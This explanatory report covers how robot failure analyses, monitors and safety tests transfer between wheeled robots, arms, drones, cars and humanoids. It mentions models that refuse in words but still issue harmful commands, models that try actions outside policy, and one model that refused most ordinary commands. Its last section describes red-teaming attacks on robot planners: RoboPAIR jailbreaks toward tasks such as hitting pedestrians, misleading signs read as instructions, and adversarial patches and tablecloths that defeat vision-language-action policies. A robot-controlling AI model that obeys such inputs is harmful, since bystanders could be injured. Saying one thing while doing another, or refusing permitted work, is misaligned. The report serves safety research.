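# Transferring Failure Analysis and Safety Tests Between Different Kinds of Robot

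## Robot bodies, failures and the kinds of evidence that might transfer

Failure analysis is the study of how and why a machine goes wrong, and safety testing is the attempt to discover this before anyone gets hurt. Engineers often do both on a single robot, such as an arm in a laboratory or a car on a test track. Transfer means using the results to draw conclusions about a different kind of robot. This is difficult because the robots differ in embodiment, or body, which means a robot's physical form, sensors, actuators (the motors and other parts that move it) and low-level controller.

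A wheeled robot in an office might fail to notice a glass wall. Many mobile robots map their surroundings with LiDAR, a sensor that times laser pulses to measure distance. *GlassGuard* (2026), which tested a glass-mapping method over 2.1 km of driving by a wheeled robot, describes LiDAR returns from glass as highly variable and unreliable. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that LiDAR detects glass reliably only under favourable conditions, such as close range and a nearly head-on beam. A camera does not help much, because it mostly records what is behind the glass or reflected in it.

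A drone maker can use almost all of this diagnosis. A drone with a similar LiDAR very likely has the same blind spot, because light behaves the same way at any altitude. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) combines sensors to detect glass in flight. The drone in *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) also touches a suspected pane to confirm that it is there. A car in traffic can't test for glass by touch, though it also meets fewer panes across its path. A robot arm that relies on a depth camera may knock over a drinking glass for much the same optical reason, although an arm bolted to a bench can't drive into a wall. A humanoid could walk into a wall or knock over a glass, and it could also fall as a result.

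The optical part of a failure analysis applies to any robot with the same kind of sensor, but the damage the failure causes and the remedy for it depend on the rest of the robot.

### The layers of a robot

Most modern robots have roughly the same sequence of parts. Sensors produce raw readings, and perception software turns them into objects, distances and free space. A planner chooses what to do next. A low-level controller turns that choice into motor commands, correcting them many times a second, and the hardware (joints, wheels, rotors, grippers) moves the robot. In the glass example, the error starts at the sensor and appears in perception as a gap in the map. The planner then routes the robot through what looks like open floor, and the controller follows that route correctly.

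Some robots merge the middle of this sequence into a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a model that turns camera images and a language instruction directly into robot actions, with no separate map or plan for an engineer to inspect. Other robots put a slower reasoning model on top of a VLA policy. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from Grid Robotics, describes that arrangement as three roles. System 2 interprets the request, picks the next step and checks the outcome. System 1 supplies skills such as grasping, navigation and object detection. System 0 controls the body in real time, handling balance for a humanoid, gait for a four-legged robot, trajectory tracking for an arm and chassis control for a wheeled base.

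Lower levels depend more on the robot's body. System 0 has to account for the robot's dynamics, while skills depend on the observations and actions that the body makes available. The paper's example at the top level is a strategy of looking in the drawer before the cabinet. This might work on many robots, but only if the new one has suitable access and can see what it needs to.

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a robot's body as a tuple, e = (K, G, L, D). K is kinematics, meaning the links, joint limits and reachable space. G is geometry, including the collision footprint. L holds the limits on speed, acceleration, torque and braking, and D holds the dynamics, such as stopping distance and the steepest slope the robot can cross. The list is useful for seeing how two robots differ, but it leaves out the sensors, which the glass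 example depends on.

Different robots increasingly have their upper layers in common. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that one Google DeepMind VLA model controls both the Apollo 2 humanoid and a two-armed Franka platform, while a separate model does the planning. A smaller version adapts to new two-armed robots within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), this smaller version is based on the company's Gemma models. Roboticists call a pretrained vision or language model used in this way a backbone, and they build a robot's policy or planner on it. If an attacker finds a flaw in a backbone, every robot built on it may have the same flaw. Both sources are the developer's own accounts of capability, and Parada's announcement gives no failure rates for the separate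 bodies.

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys manipulation robots, so it offers little evidence about cars or drones. It finds that developers can often reuse task meaning, perception, training data and software interfaces across robots. For each new robot, they must still match the outputs to its controller and ensure stable contact and safe stopping. For example, two robots may accept the same command to move the gripper slightly forward but press on an object with different amounts of force.

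Three of the researchers also sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by the stage at which most of the work remains on a new robot. They placed none in the safety and recovery stage, which Domae and colleagues read as a sign that safe stopping has not yet become a central research target. That seems plausible, but the empty category is weaker evidence than it looks because each system was assigned only one main stage. A system that still struggles with contact counts under contact even if nobody has worked out how it should stop. The researchers also found the stages hard to judge. All three agreed on 10 of the 21 placements, compared with 16 of 21 when they classified what the systems share.

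### Failure, vulnerability, hazard and harm

A failure is a departure from what the robot's makers or users meant it to do. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates a failure from the steps that lead to it, in a scheme that fits robots well. A fault is the cause, such as a LiDAR that cannot detect glass. An error is the part of the system's state that the fault has corrupted, such as a map that shows open floor where there is a glass wall. A failure occurs only when the error affects the robot's outward behaviour. Many errors never do, as when the robot's route doesn't go near the wall missing from its map.

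A vulnerability is a weakness through which an attacker or an unlucky input can cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues classify it as an internal fault that lets an external fault do damage. For example, a robot's blind spot for glass is an internal fault that lets a pane, the external fault, cause a failure.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the standard ISO 12100, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, harm as physical injury or damage to health, and risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Its definition of harm leaves out damage to property, animals and the environment. Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), includes property and the environment. Two teams comparing robots could therefore count the same crash differently. If a drone smashes a shop window without injuring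 anyone, it has caused harm under the IEC definition but not under the ISO one.

A safety failure is a failure that causes harm or breaks a safety limit, such as a maximum speed near people. A robot that stops in front of the glass and never delivers its parcel has failed, but safely. A robot can also deliver the parcel but break the speed limit on the way, which is a safety failure even though the task succeeded. *EAST* (2026), a project on fault injection for embodied AI, bases its taxonomy on this distinction. It set aside reports of task failure that had no separate evidence about safety. Of 94 entries mapped to categories, it kept 81 as direct support, each of which documents a safety consequence or a safety condition observable apart from task success. Counting the failed tasks of two robots therefore does not compare their safety.

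### Five things that might transfer

People who say that a safety finding "transfers" can mean that any of at least five things does: a vulnerability, an explanation, a monitor, a test procedure, or a verdict that the robot is safe. The assumptions needed for transfer get stronger roughly in that order.

Transferring a vulnerability means claiming that the weakness exists on the new robot too. For this to be true, the new robot must contain the weak component and encounter the input that triggers it. A drone that flies indoors with the same LiDAR satisfies both conditions. This kind of transfer is the easiest to check because one successful demonstration confirms it.

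An explanation of why a failure happened can be wrong for the new robot even when the vulnerability is present and the outcome looks identical. Suppose that a humanoid also walks into a glass wall. Its LiDAR may have missed the pane, its planner may have mistaken the detected pane for an open door, or both may have worked but the robot could not stop mid-stride without falling. The wheeled robot's explanation applies only in the first case, and a better LiDAR would not fix the other two. For the explanation to transfer, the robots must share the whole path from fault to failure as well as the weak part. There is some evidence that causes vary a good deal between settings. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) analyzes 4,772 failures of robot agents. In three of its test suites, 28 to 38% of the failures had a cognitive root cause, compared with under 8% in ten others, including HumanoidBench. The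 suites differ in their tasks as well as their robots, so these figures cannot show how much of the difference comes from the body.

A monitor is a program that watches a running robot and raises an alarm when it predicts or detects a failure. It has to turn an explanation into a number that a computer can read in time. To transfer a monitor, the new robot must produce the same signal, and a given value must mean the same thing on both robots. Domae and colleagues point out that this can fail for touch, because a tactile reading of the same size may correspond to a different state of contact on another robot. The alarm must also come early enough for the new robot to stop. An alarm half a second before impact gives a robot moving at 0.5 m/s a margin of 25 cm, which is probably enough, but it gives a car at 15 m/s only 7.5 m, well short of its braking distance.

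For a test procedure, the concern is coverage rather than a single kind of failure. Engineers can recalibrate a monitor on data from the new robot, but a test has to provoke the failures that matter for that robot, including ones the old robot could not have. A glass-wall course for a wheeled robot, for example, has no wind or stairs, so it cannot provoke failures caused by either. Rerunning the procedure may be easy, so the five kinds of evidence are not strictly ordered by ease of reuse, but believing that a pass still measures the same thing requires a stronger assumption.

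*ROSClaw* (2026) connected the same language models, through the same tool interface, to a small wheeled TurtleBot3, a four-legged Go2 and a G1 humanoid. The interface code needed no changes, though each robot got its own list of capabilities and its own safety settings. The researchers tested the TurtleBot3 on 20 tasks, the Go2 on 14 and the G1 on 10, because they removed tasks that a robot could not attempt. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the planner, completion fell from 86.5% on the TurtleBot3 to 76.5% on the G1. Since the task lists differ, these results don't show how much of that fall is due to the body.

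The safety results from the same work are more encouraging, because the gap between models carried over from one robot to another. Llama 4 attempted actions outside the robot's permitted policy 4.8 times as often as GPT-5.2 on the TurtleBot3, 4.0 times as often on the Go2 and 3.9 times as often on the G1. The rates themselves did not carry over, as attempts became more frequent on the more complex robots, which offer more actions to misuse. The ratios are rough, with only 50 prompts per model on each of the Go2 and the G1, and the software blocked every attempt, so the results cover requests, not accidents.

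A vulnerability needs only one situation in which the robot fails, but a verdict of "safe" means that the risk stays acceptable in every situation within the intended use. Applying that verdict to another robot requires assuming that the known hazards are no worse on the new body and that it adds no others. ISO defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and both can change with the body, since a heavier robot hits harder and a robot that works among people has more chances to hit someone. Even stopping, the usual response to trouble, has different effects on different bodies, because a bolted-down arm stays in place while a drone that stops its motors in flight falls.

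Zhong and colleagues build this asymmetry into their design. They propose that robots share one learned predictor of collisions and progress, but that stopping distance, footprint, joint limits and traversable slope "must not be shared across platforms". Each robot has a separate, exact check for those, which no confidence score from the predictor can override. The closed-loop tests took place only in LIBERO-Long, a simulated set of manipulation tasks, so the division is reasonable on engineering grounds but has not been tested on several robot bodies.

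### The problem as the May 2026 survey states it

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from Fudan University that draws on more than 500 papers, lists the generalization of safety across embodiments and tasks as an open challenge. Li and colleagues argue that humanoids, cars, drones and other robots differ so much in dynamics, perception, interaction and potential for harm that vulnerabilities found on one "often fail to transfer to another". Developers also tend to tailor safety measures to one robot, task or environment. Li and colleagues find no widely adopted taxonomy of failures that applies across platforms, and no common protocol for stress tests, which apply disturbances or faults to find the conditions under which a robot fails. Without these, researchers struggle to reproduce one another's results or to apply lessons from warehouse robots to assistive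 humanoids.

One of the three remedies Li and colleagues propose is a modular safety layer between low-level control and the task specification. The obvious candidate is a safety filter, a program that changes a command when it would break a safety limit. The design by Zhong and colleagues suggests that many robots might use a filter at the same place in their software, but each body would need its own limits.

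They also want common representations for unsafe states and risk signals. A risk signal is a number that rises as harm or failure becomes more likely or more severe. Any such number has the same problem as tactile readings. Robots can easily report a value between 0 and 1 in the same format, but making 0.7 indicate the same level of risk on an arm as on a car takes much more work.

The last proposal is for evaluation protocols that factor out the details of the body but still account for each robot's harm profile, meaning the kind and severity of damage it can do. This is probably the hardest of the three to define, because mass, speed and reach are details of the body that also determine the damage. A protocol would have to leave them out when setting the task but include them when scoring the result.

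The survey claims that findings often fail to transfer, but the paragraph containing that claim cites no study and gives no rate, so "often" could mean a third of the time or nearly always. The survey also does not say which of the five kinds of transfer tends to fail. Elsewhere it warns that flaws in shared vision encoders propagate to every system downstream, which implies that some vulnerabilities transfer easily. The two statements are compatible if flaws in shared layers spread while flaws tied to sensors, controllers and hardware mostly do not. To test that, someone would have to take weaknesses found on one robot, try each on another, and record which layer each one was in.

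## Why the same fault has different consequences in different bodies

Two robots can share a fault and still come to different ends, because one has the time and space to recover and the other doesn't. Control engineers describe a moving machine with an equation that makes this easier to see:

x' = f_e(x, u)

The state x contains the quantities needed to predict the motion, such as a car's position, heading and speed. The command u is what the controller sends to the actuators, and x' is the rate at which the state changes. The function f_e describes the physics of body e, so the same command can produce a different motion on a different robot.

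### Which states a robot can still recover from

A car moving at 15 m/s toward a wall 5 m away has not crashed yet, but it can no longer brake in time. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to separate states like this from recoverable ones. It starts with a safety margin h(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative once the robot has failed. The value of a state, V_e(x), is the smallest margin the robot will have from then on if it acts optimally. A state is recoverable if V_e(x) is zero or more; if the value is negative, the robot will eventually fail whatever it does.

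When time moves in discrete steps, the value satisfies

V_e(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of V_e(next state) }

A state's value is the lower of its current margin and the best value the robot can reach with its next command. The next state depends on f_e, and the maximum covers only the commands that the actuators can carry out. Weaker brakes or motors remove some of those commands. If nothing else changes, this can make a recoverable state unrecoverable, but never the reverse.

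Many manipulation policies specify how the gripper should move but not how the joints should. Tabbara and colleagues point out that arms with different link lengths and joint limits then move their elbows through different parts of the room, so an action that is safe for one arm can make another hit something.

Delay shrinks the set of recoverable states further. For τ seconds the robot carries on with its old command, so it has to avoid failing during that time and also end up in a state that is still recoverable. For a car that brakes in a straight line from speed v with deceleration a, the distance to the obstacle must be at least

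vτ + v²/(2a)

Both τ and a depend on the robot, so Zhong and colleagues have good reason to keep stopping distance out of the part of their system that robots share.

### Losing control for 0.3 seconds

Suppose a program hangs and four robots each go 0.3 s without control action. The table shows what simple physics predicts for each robot, taking g as 9.81 m/s².

| Body | Assumption during the gap | Formula | Result after 0.3 s |
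|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 15 m/s | It keeps its speed | vτ | 4.5 m travelled before braking starts |
| Arm at 0.25 m/s | It keeps its speed | vτ | 7.5 cm travelled |
| Hovering drone | No thrust, no air resistance | ½gτ² and gτ | 0.44 m lower, falling at 2.9 m/s |
| Humanoid, centre of mass at 0.9 m | The point of pressure under the foot stays put | e^(ωτ), with ω = √(g/z) | Unstable part of a balance error 2.7 times larger |

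Whether the robot can still recover depends on how much room it had. If the car can brake at 7 m/s², a plausible figure for a dry road, it needs 16.1 m to stop from 15 m/s. If an obstacle is 18 m ahead when the gap begins, the car can stop in time by braking then, but not by braking after the gap. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 28.1 m and could not stop in time even without the fault.

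An arm that slows at 2 m/s² needs another 1.6 cm to stop once control returns. The distance it travels during the gap is about 80% of its total stopping distance, compared with about 22% for the car on the dry road. Faster software would therefore cut the arm's stopping distance by a much larger proportion than the car's.

The drone has to stop its fall as well as restart its motors. If its maximum thrust is twice its weight, it can slow down as fast as it sped up, so it loses 0.88 m of height in total. If its maximum thrust is only 1.5 times its weight, it loses 1.32 m. Both figures assume that it stays level and that full thrust returns at once. A drone 2 m up would recover in either case, but one 0.5 m up would hit the ground.

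For the humanoid, the usual simplification is an inverted pendulum, with all the mass at a constant height z on top of a leg that weighs nothing. Let c be the horizontal position of the centre of mass and p the point under the foot where the ground pushes back. Then

c'' = ω²(c − p)

The solution has one part that decays and one that grows. The growing part is the distance between p and c + c'/ω, which increases by a factor of e^(ωτ) in τ seconds. With z = 0.9 m, ω is about 3.3 per second, which gives the factor of 2.7.

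Suppose the pressure point stays under the ankle during the gap and the toes extend 10 cm in front of the ankle. An initial error of 3 cm grows to about 8 cm, and the robot can still push itself back by shifting its weight onto its toes. An initial error of 4 cm grows to nearly 11 cm, which is beyond the toes, so the robot will fall unless it takes a step.

The bodies also respond differently to a longer gap. If the gap doubles to 0.6 s, the distances for the car and the arm double, but the drone's free fall quadruples to 1.77 m and the humanoid's error grows by a factor of about 7.2. Finding that an arm tolerates twice the delay is therefore very little evidence that a humanoid would.

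Calling this the same fault is imprecise, because the comparison depends on what each robot's hardware does when commands stop arriving. The car and the arm keep moving at their old speed, whereas the drone loses thrust. If the drone's motors kept their last setting instead, it would stay roughly where it was in still air. The humanoid calculation assumes that the legs stay stiff, but if the joints went limp, the robot would fold at the knees. An engineer has to find out separately how each robot responds. The distances also don't measure injury, which needs a separate scale.

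### Safe states, and whether stopping is one

A safe state is a condition that a robot can enter after a fault, and remain in, without causing harm. An industrial arm can often reach one quickly. If its brakes clamp the joints when the power goes off, cutting power stops the arm and keeps it still. A light arm without brakes may instead sag or drop under its own weight.

A car can also stand still without power, but stopping in a fast lane endangers everyone behind it. It needs working steering, brakes and some perception until it reaches a safe place to stop. A drone needs a clear place to land and enough control to get there. Descending from 50 m at 2 m/s takes 25 s. Both robots must keep working for a while after the fault, so their designers need backups for the parts that take them to safety.

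A standing humanoid has much less time. In the pendulum model, a 1 cm error grows to 10 cm in 0.7 s if nothing corrects it. The robot's motors have to keep balancing it even when it stands still. Crouching or sitting down may put it in a safe state, but it needs power to get there. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists control that tolerates hardware failures and falls among recent research trends. A standard for humanoids is still in draft.

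"Stop" can mean at least two different commands. Cutting power suits an arm with brakes but makes a humanoid fall. Holding position suits the humanoid but fails if the fault is in the motors or the power supply. Stopping is still an attractive rule because it removes the energy of motion and needs no complicated plan that could itself go wrong. For a small wheeled robot in an office, it is probably the right response to most faults.

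Either command can be harmful even for a bolted-down arm. If the arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, the brakes will keep the hand pinned when the person needs the arm to back off or go slack. If the arm freezes while holding a pan over a lit stove, the pan keeps getting hotter. A gripper that opens when it loses power drops whatever it was holding, perhaps onto a person below. If the arm is sharing a heavy load with a person, letting go leaves them with all the weight.

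In these cases the margin h depends on force, heat or support as well as speed. Stopping sets the speed to zero but leaves the force, heat and support unchanged. The right response depends on what the arm is doing at the time, so a fallback based on the body alone will sometimes be wrong.

Tests of fallbacks on real humanoids are scarce. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports a single trial in which researchers disconnected the camera of a Unitree G1 during an interaction, and the robot stayed still instead of acting on old images. The language model controlling the robot, qwen3:30b, had refused 62% of commands in simulation, so this trial can't show whether the robot stayed still because it lost the camera or because the model would have refused the command anyway. The researchers count such blanket refusal as a failure, even though it eliminated safety violations in simulation.

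The G1's language model could safely withhold movement only because the robot's lower control layers kept it upright. A drone's planner can safely make the same decision if the flight controller holds a hover and the battery lasts, and a car's planner can do so only if the car is somewhere it can stay.

### What the robot sees and touches

The body also determines what the robot can see. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested models that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Without retraining, one model, CMA, reached the goal in 16.0% of episodes on a humanoid, 11.0% on a wheeled robot and 4.7% on a four-legged robot whose camera sits about half a metre above the floor. After training on data from the four-legged robot, it reached the goal in 17.0% of episodes on that robot. The trouble therefore came largely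 from the mismatch between the robot's low view and the model's original training data, not from a hard limit set by the camera's height.

Wang and colleagues also varied the camera height while keeping the robot the same. On the humanoid, a version of CMA set up for a camera at 1.8 m, close to the robot's own, succeeded more often than one set up for 1.2 m (13.6% against 10.3% in unfamiliar buildings). The effect on safety was less clear, with falls dropping from 21.1% to 17.2% in familiar buildings but rising from 15.2% to 16.1% in unfamiliar ones.

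Walking shakes a humanoid's camera, an effect that tests with smoothly moving cameras miss. *HumanoidVLN* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) therefore records video from simulated humanoids as they walk. Its four humanoids carry cameras at heights from 1.11 m to 1.72 m, so even robots of the same general kind have quite different views of a room.

A robot's sensors affect which conditions are dangerous for it. When Wang and colleagues dimmed the lights, the success rate of NaVid, a model that uses only colour images, fell from 22.4% to 10.0%. The success rate of CMA, which also uses depth, fell only from 18.8% to 17.4%. The two models differ in much more than their sensors, so the comparison can't show that depth sensing made the difference, but the result is consistent with depth measurements degrading less in dim light.

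A robot's own body can also affect what its cameras see. A humanoid's hands can block its view of the object it is reaching for, and a wrist camera always has part of the gripper in frame. A vision model that has only seen one gripper may misinterpret images of another. Domae and colleagues cite three methods (Mirage, SHADOW and RoVi-Aug) that reduce the visual differences between bodies, which suggests that other researchers have found these differences to be an obstacle.

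A robot can also see its surroundings well and still misjudge itself. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), researchers moved a navigation agent onto a physical Go2, a four-legged robot. The agent was often able to recognize things and reason over a few steps. Its failures were concentrated in body awareness, commands whose effect it had not checked, and keeping track of space from one view to the next. The study covers 31 hand-designed episodes, so it shows the kinds of failure to expect but not how common they are.

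*EmbodiSteer* (2026) demonstrated the elbow problem on two real arms, a UR5 and a Franka Panda. It trained one policy per task on demonstrations from a handheld gripper with no arm attached, then ran the policies on both arms. The policies often moved the gripper sensibly but took no account of the arm behind it, which could hit obstacles. The obstacles were light enough to push aside, so a robot could collide and still finish the task. *EmbodiSteer* therefore recorded collisions separately from success.

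Once a robot touches something, a small difference in position can cause a large difference in force. If contact behaves like a spring with stiffness k, a position error δ adds a force of kδ. An error of 5 mm adds 2.5 N when the gripper and object together have a stiffness of 500 N/m, but 100 N at 20,000 N/m. The same error could therefore make a soft gripper press lightly on an object and a stiff one break it. The stiffness values are illustrative, and a real controller may limit the force first.

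*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, says that engineers have to recheck spatial limits against a new robot's geometry, sensor calibration, payload and tools. Safety claims about contact are even more specific to the body, since they depend on properties such as how far the gripper yields under force.

### Experiments that come close to changing only the body

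A clean experiment would run robots that differ only in their bodies with the same planner, scene and fault, and measure collisions, falls or injuries. No published study appears to have done this. A few comparisons come fairly close, all in simulation.

Tabbara and colleagues gave five two-armed robots the same five tasks and added an obstacle that the motion planner ignored. In the baseline runs, which had no safety filter, collision rates ranged from 51.6% on the Piper robot to 75.2% on the ARX-X5. With 250 episodes per robot, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The body seems to have mattered a good deal, though the researchers placed the obstacle along each robot's planned path, so its position may have differed between robots.

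Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolation*, ran four navigation models on a wheeled, a four-legged and a humanoid robot. The wheeled robot failed mostly by stopping too early or by reaching the goal without reporting that it had finished. On the humanoid, falls made up 60 to 80% of failures. Sun and colleagues explain that a wheeled base stays upright when its software pauses, but a humanoid has to balance the whole time, so similar software flaws make it fall.

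The pendulum calculation supports that explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the robots seem to have been tested on different episodes, with the four-legged one facing most of the stairs. The study also measured the share of time each robot spent within 1.2 m of people it should avoid, and found no consistent pattern across robots. The humanoid was worst with two of the models, the four-legged robot with one and the wheeled robot with the other. A body that is more dangerous in one respect is therefore not necessarily more dangerous overall.

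The comparison by Pham and colleagues is better controlled. They ran four navigation models on four humanoids, using the same 933 episodes and instructions each time. On three of the robots, between 2.7% and 10.0% of episodes included a fall. On the Unitree H1, between 27.1% and 71.0% did, depending on the model. The H1 therefore fell more often than every other robot, whichever model controlled it.

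The reason is less obvious. The H1 is the tallest of the four robots at 1.80 m, and in the pendulum model a higher centre of mass makes errors grow more slowly, so on that basis alone it should have had more time to recover than the others. It also has 10 joints in its lower body where the others have 12, and each robot has its own learned walking policy. Pham and colleagues suggest that body shape, walking policy and controller settings may all contribute. Since the body includes the low-level controller, the experiment does show that the body has a large effect on falls, but it can't show how much of that effect would remain if the H1 had a better walking policy.

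Their results also show that robots with similar success rates can fall at very different rates. With the model JanusVLN, two of the humanoids reached the goal about equally often (50.4% and 49.8%), but one fell in 2.8% of episodes and the other in 10.0%. The study included 20 episodes on a real G1, but these compared navigation errors in simulation and reality, so they don't validate the fall rates.

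Wang and colleagues tested the same humanoid with its walking dynamics switched on and off. The robot never fell with the dynamics off. With them on, and using a model trained on data without realistic walking, it fell in 25.7% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings, and its success rate dropped from 21.3% to 13.5%. Training the model on data from realistic walking instead reduced falls to 18.6% and raised success to 18.8%. Some of the danger therefore came from a mismatch between the planner and the body, which training could reduce, but most of the falls remained.

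## Which attacks carry over between robots

In their survey, Li and colleagues claim that vulnerabilities often fail to transfer between robot bodies, but they also warn that flaws in shared vision encoders spread to every robot built on them. Attacks are a good way to check both claims, because researchers can try the same attack on another robot and count how often it works.

An attack can carry over in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, the same method works on other robots, but the attacker has to adapt it to each one. In the strong sense, the same sentence, picture or sound works on other robots unchanged, so an attacker could hang copies of one poster in a hundred warehouses.

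### Language models

The best-known attack on several kinds of robot is RoboPAIR, which Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues described in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024). A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. RoboPAIR searches for jailbreaks automatically. One language model writes a request, the robot's model responds, a third model scores how harmful the response is, and a fourth checks that the commands in the response exist on that robot. The program uses the scores to revise the request, for up to ten rounds.

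The researchers attacked three systems. Dolphins is a self-driving model that makes driving plans from video clips. The Jackal is a small wheeled robot that used GPT-4o as its planner in this study. The Unitree Go2 is a robot dog that takes voice commands and appeared to run GPT-3.5. For each system, the researchers chose seven harmful tasks, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and attempted each one five times.

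| System | Plain request | PAIR | RoboPAIR | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins driving model | 5/35 | 9/35 | 35/35 | A written plan that would be dangerous if a car followed it |
| Jackal wheeled robot | 1/35 | 5/35 | 35/35 | Actions by the robot toward the harmful goal |
| Go2 robot dog | 3/35 | 17/35 | 35/35 | Physical performance of the requested action |

The researchers developed RoboPAIR from PAIR, an attack on chatbots. PAIR has no information about the robot, so its requests often led to explanations instead of actions, or to commands that the robot didn't have. RoboPAIR did better because the researchers gave it each robot's list of commands and examples of harmful actions for that robot, so it wrote different requests for each system. RoboPAIR's perfect scores show that one method worked on all three systems, but not that a request that worked on the Jackal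 would also work on the dog.

A simpler attack came closer to reusing the same input across robots. Robey and colleagues put each harmful request inside a hand-written template and succeeded in 33, 30 and 31 of 35 attempts on the three systems, respectively. The requests still changed from robot to robot, but the trick in the template didn't depend on whether the robot had wheels or legs.

In the Go2 experiment, the researchers also found working attacks without using the robot dog's legs, motors or sensors in the search. They ran RoboPAIR offline, on OpenAI's model loaded with the dog's own instructions, and then read the resulting requests aloud to the real dog. The success rates are mostly out of date, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are several generations old.

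In a later survey, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) point out that jailbreaking a robot's planner may still achieve nothing, because the output must also be a valid series of commands for the particular robot. They describe a study, BadRobot, which found that improvised jailbreaks often produce no physical action. BadRobot also found that a model can refuse in words but issue the harmful commands anyway. A safety test that checks only the model's verbal reply would count this as a refusal.

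The gap between Llama 4 and GPT-5.2 in the ROSClaw tests held on all three robots, which suggests that compliance depends largely on the language model. Once the model complies, the robot's actions depend on which commands are available on it.

Harmful text can also reach a planner through the camera. CHAI, an attack that Luis Burbano and colleagues published in 2025, places misleading signs where a robot with a vision-language model will read them. The researchers tested it on drone landing, aerial object tracking and driving, including with a small physical vehicle. Drones and ground vehicles shared the weakness of treating words in the scene as instructions. The signs were worded to suit each task, so CHAI is another method that works across robot bodies rather than a single sign that works on all of them.

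### Pictures that mislead robot arms

Attacks on vision make it easier to test whether an identical input carries over, because researchers can design an image against one model and show it to another. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a patch that covers 5% of the camera image. The attack relies on the idea that a VLA policy has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. The patch makes the real arm less noticeable to the model and takes its place, so the model plans from the wrong starting point.

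The patch was designed against one version of OpenVLA and tested on 12 models in LIBERO's simulated manipulation tasks. The models came from only three families, OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA, each with four versions trained on different sets of tasks. On the 11 models not used to design the patch, tasks failed 61.64% of the time on average, compared with 37.53% under the strongest earlier attack and about 13% without any attack.

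Splitting those averages by family gives a clearer picture:

| Family (models not used in the design) | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (3) | 28.7% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| UniVLA (4) | 5.1% | 18.4% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA (4) | 8.3% | 12.7% | 21.1% |

The earlier attack maximizes errors in the model's action output. It works almost perfectly on other versions of OpenVLA but adds little to the failure rate elsewhere. OpenVLA encodes movements using a fixed vocabulary of discrete steps, while the other two families represent actions differently. Fu and colleagues could not use the earlier attacks to design patches against UniVLA, because those attacks rely on OpenVLA's vocabulary. Attacks on the action output therefore seem to depend heavily on how a model encodes actions.

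Attacking the model's view of its own arm carried over much better to UniVLA, but not much better to CronusVLA. Even within UniVLA, the failure rate ranged from 25.2% on one set of tasks to 100% on another. The four UniVLA versions share an architecture, so a robot's model family isn't enough to predict how it will respond to a given patch.

Another test also changed the arm, although Fu and colleagues present it as a move from real images to simulated ones. They designed a patch using BridgeData V2, a collection of real footage of a WidowX arm, and tried it in LIBERO, which simulates a Franka Panda. On the same 11 models as before, the failure rate was 60.4%, barely lower than the 61.6% for the patch designed in LIBERO. With the same change, the failure rate under the strongest earlier attack fell from 37.5% to 17.7%.

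This is good evidence that one patch can work on two arms. It doesn't show how much the change of arm alone mattered, because the images and the version of OpenVLA used to design the patch also changed. Both robots are also arms working at a table. A drone's forward camera usually doesn't show the drone, so a patch that imitates the robot's body might have nothing to replace. A humanoid that watches its own hands seems more vulnerable, but the study did not test one.

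In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about shared backbones. They designed a patterned tablecloth to attack OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, and tested the same pattern on π0 and π0.5, two VLA policies from the company Physical Intelligence. All three policies use the SigLIP vision model. In simulation, the pattern reduced π0's success rate from 75.75% with a plain cloth to 13.25%, and π0.5's from 92.75% to 49.00%. Random patterns of similar contrast lowered the rates by only about 20 and 6 percentage points, respectively.

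The researchers then tried the cloth on X-VLA, which has a different vision backbone, Florence-2. It lowered performance by only 6.25 points, while a cloth designed directly against X-VLA lowered it by 76.9 points. X-VLA was therefore just as vulnerable to this kind of attack, but the pattern that worked on the other models mostly didn't carry over to it.

That result did not hold when Liu and colleagues moved to RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with two-armed robots. There the original cloth lowered X-VLA's performance by 39, 55 and 16 points on three tasks, even though the backbone was still different. One possible reason is that X-VLA was already much less reliable there, since a plain cloth alone lowered its performance by 18 to 34 points. The patterned cloth lowered the performance of a version of π0.5 in the same simulator by 15 points, only about 5 more than random patterns did. A shared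 backbone is probably one of several influences on whether an attack carries over, along with how well the policy copes with any unfamiliar surface.

The position of the cameras also made a large difference. In one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 98% of episodes with the plain cloth. Success fell to 88% when only the fixed camera saw the pattern, 75% when only the wrist camera saw it, and 34% when both did. A robot with the same model but cameras in different positions might respond quite differently to the same cloth.

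### Defending arms from these attacks

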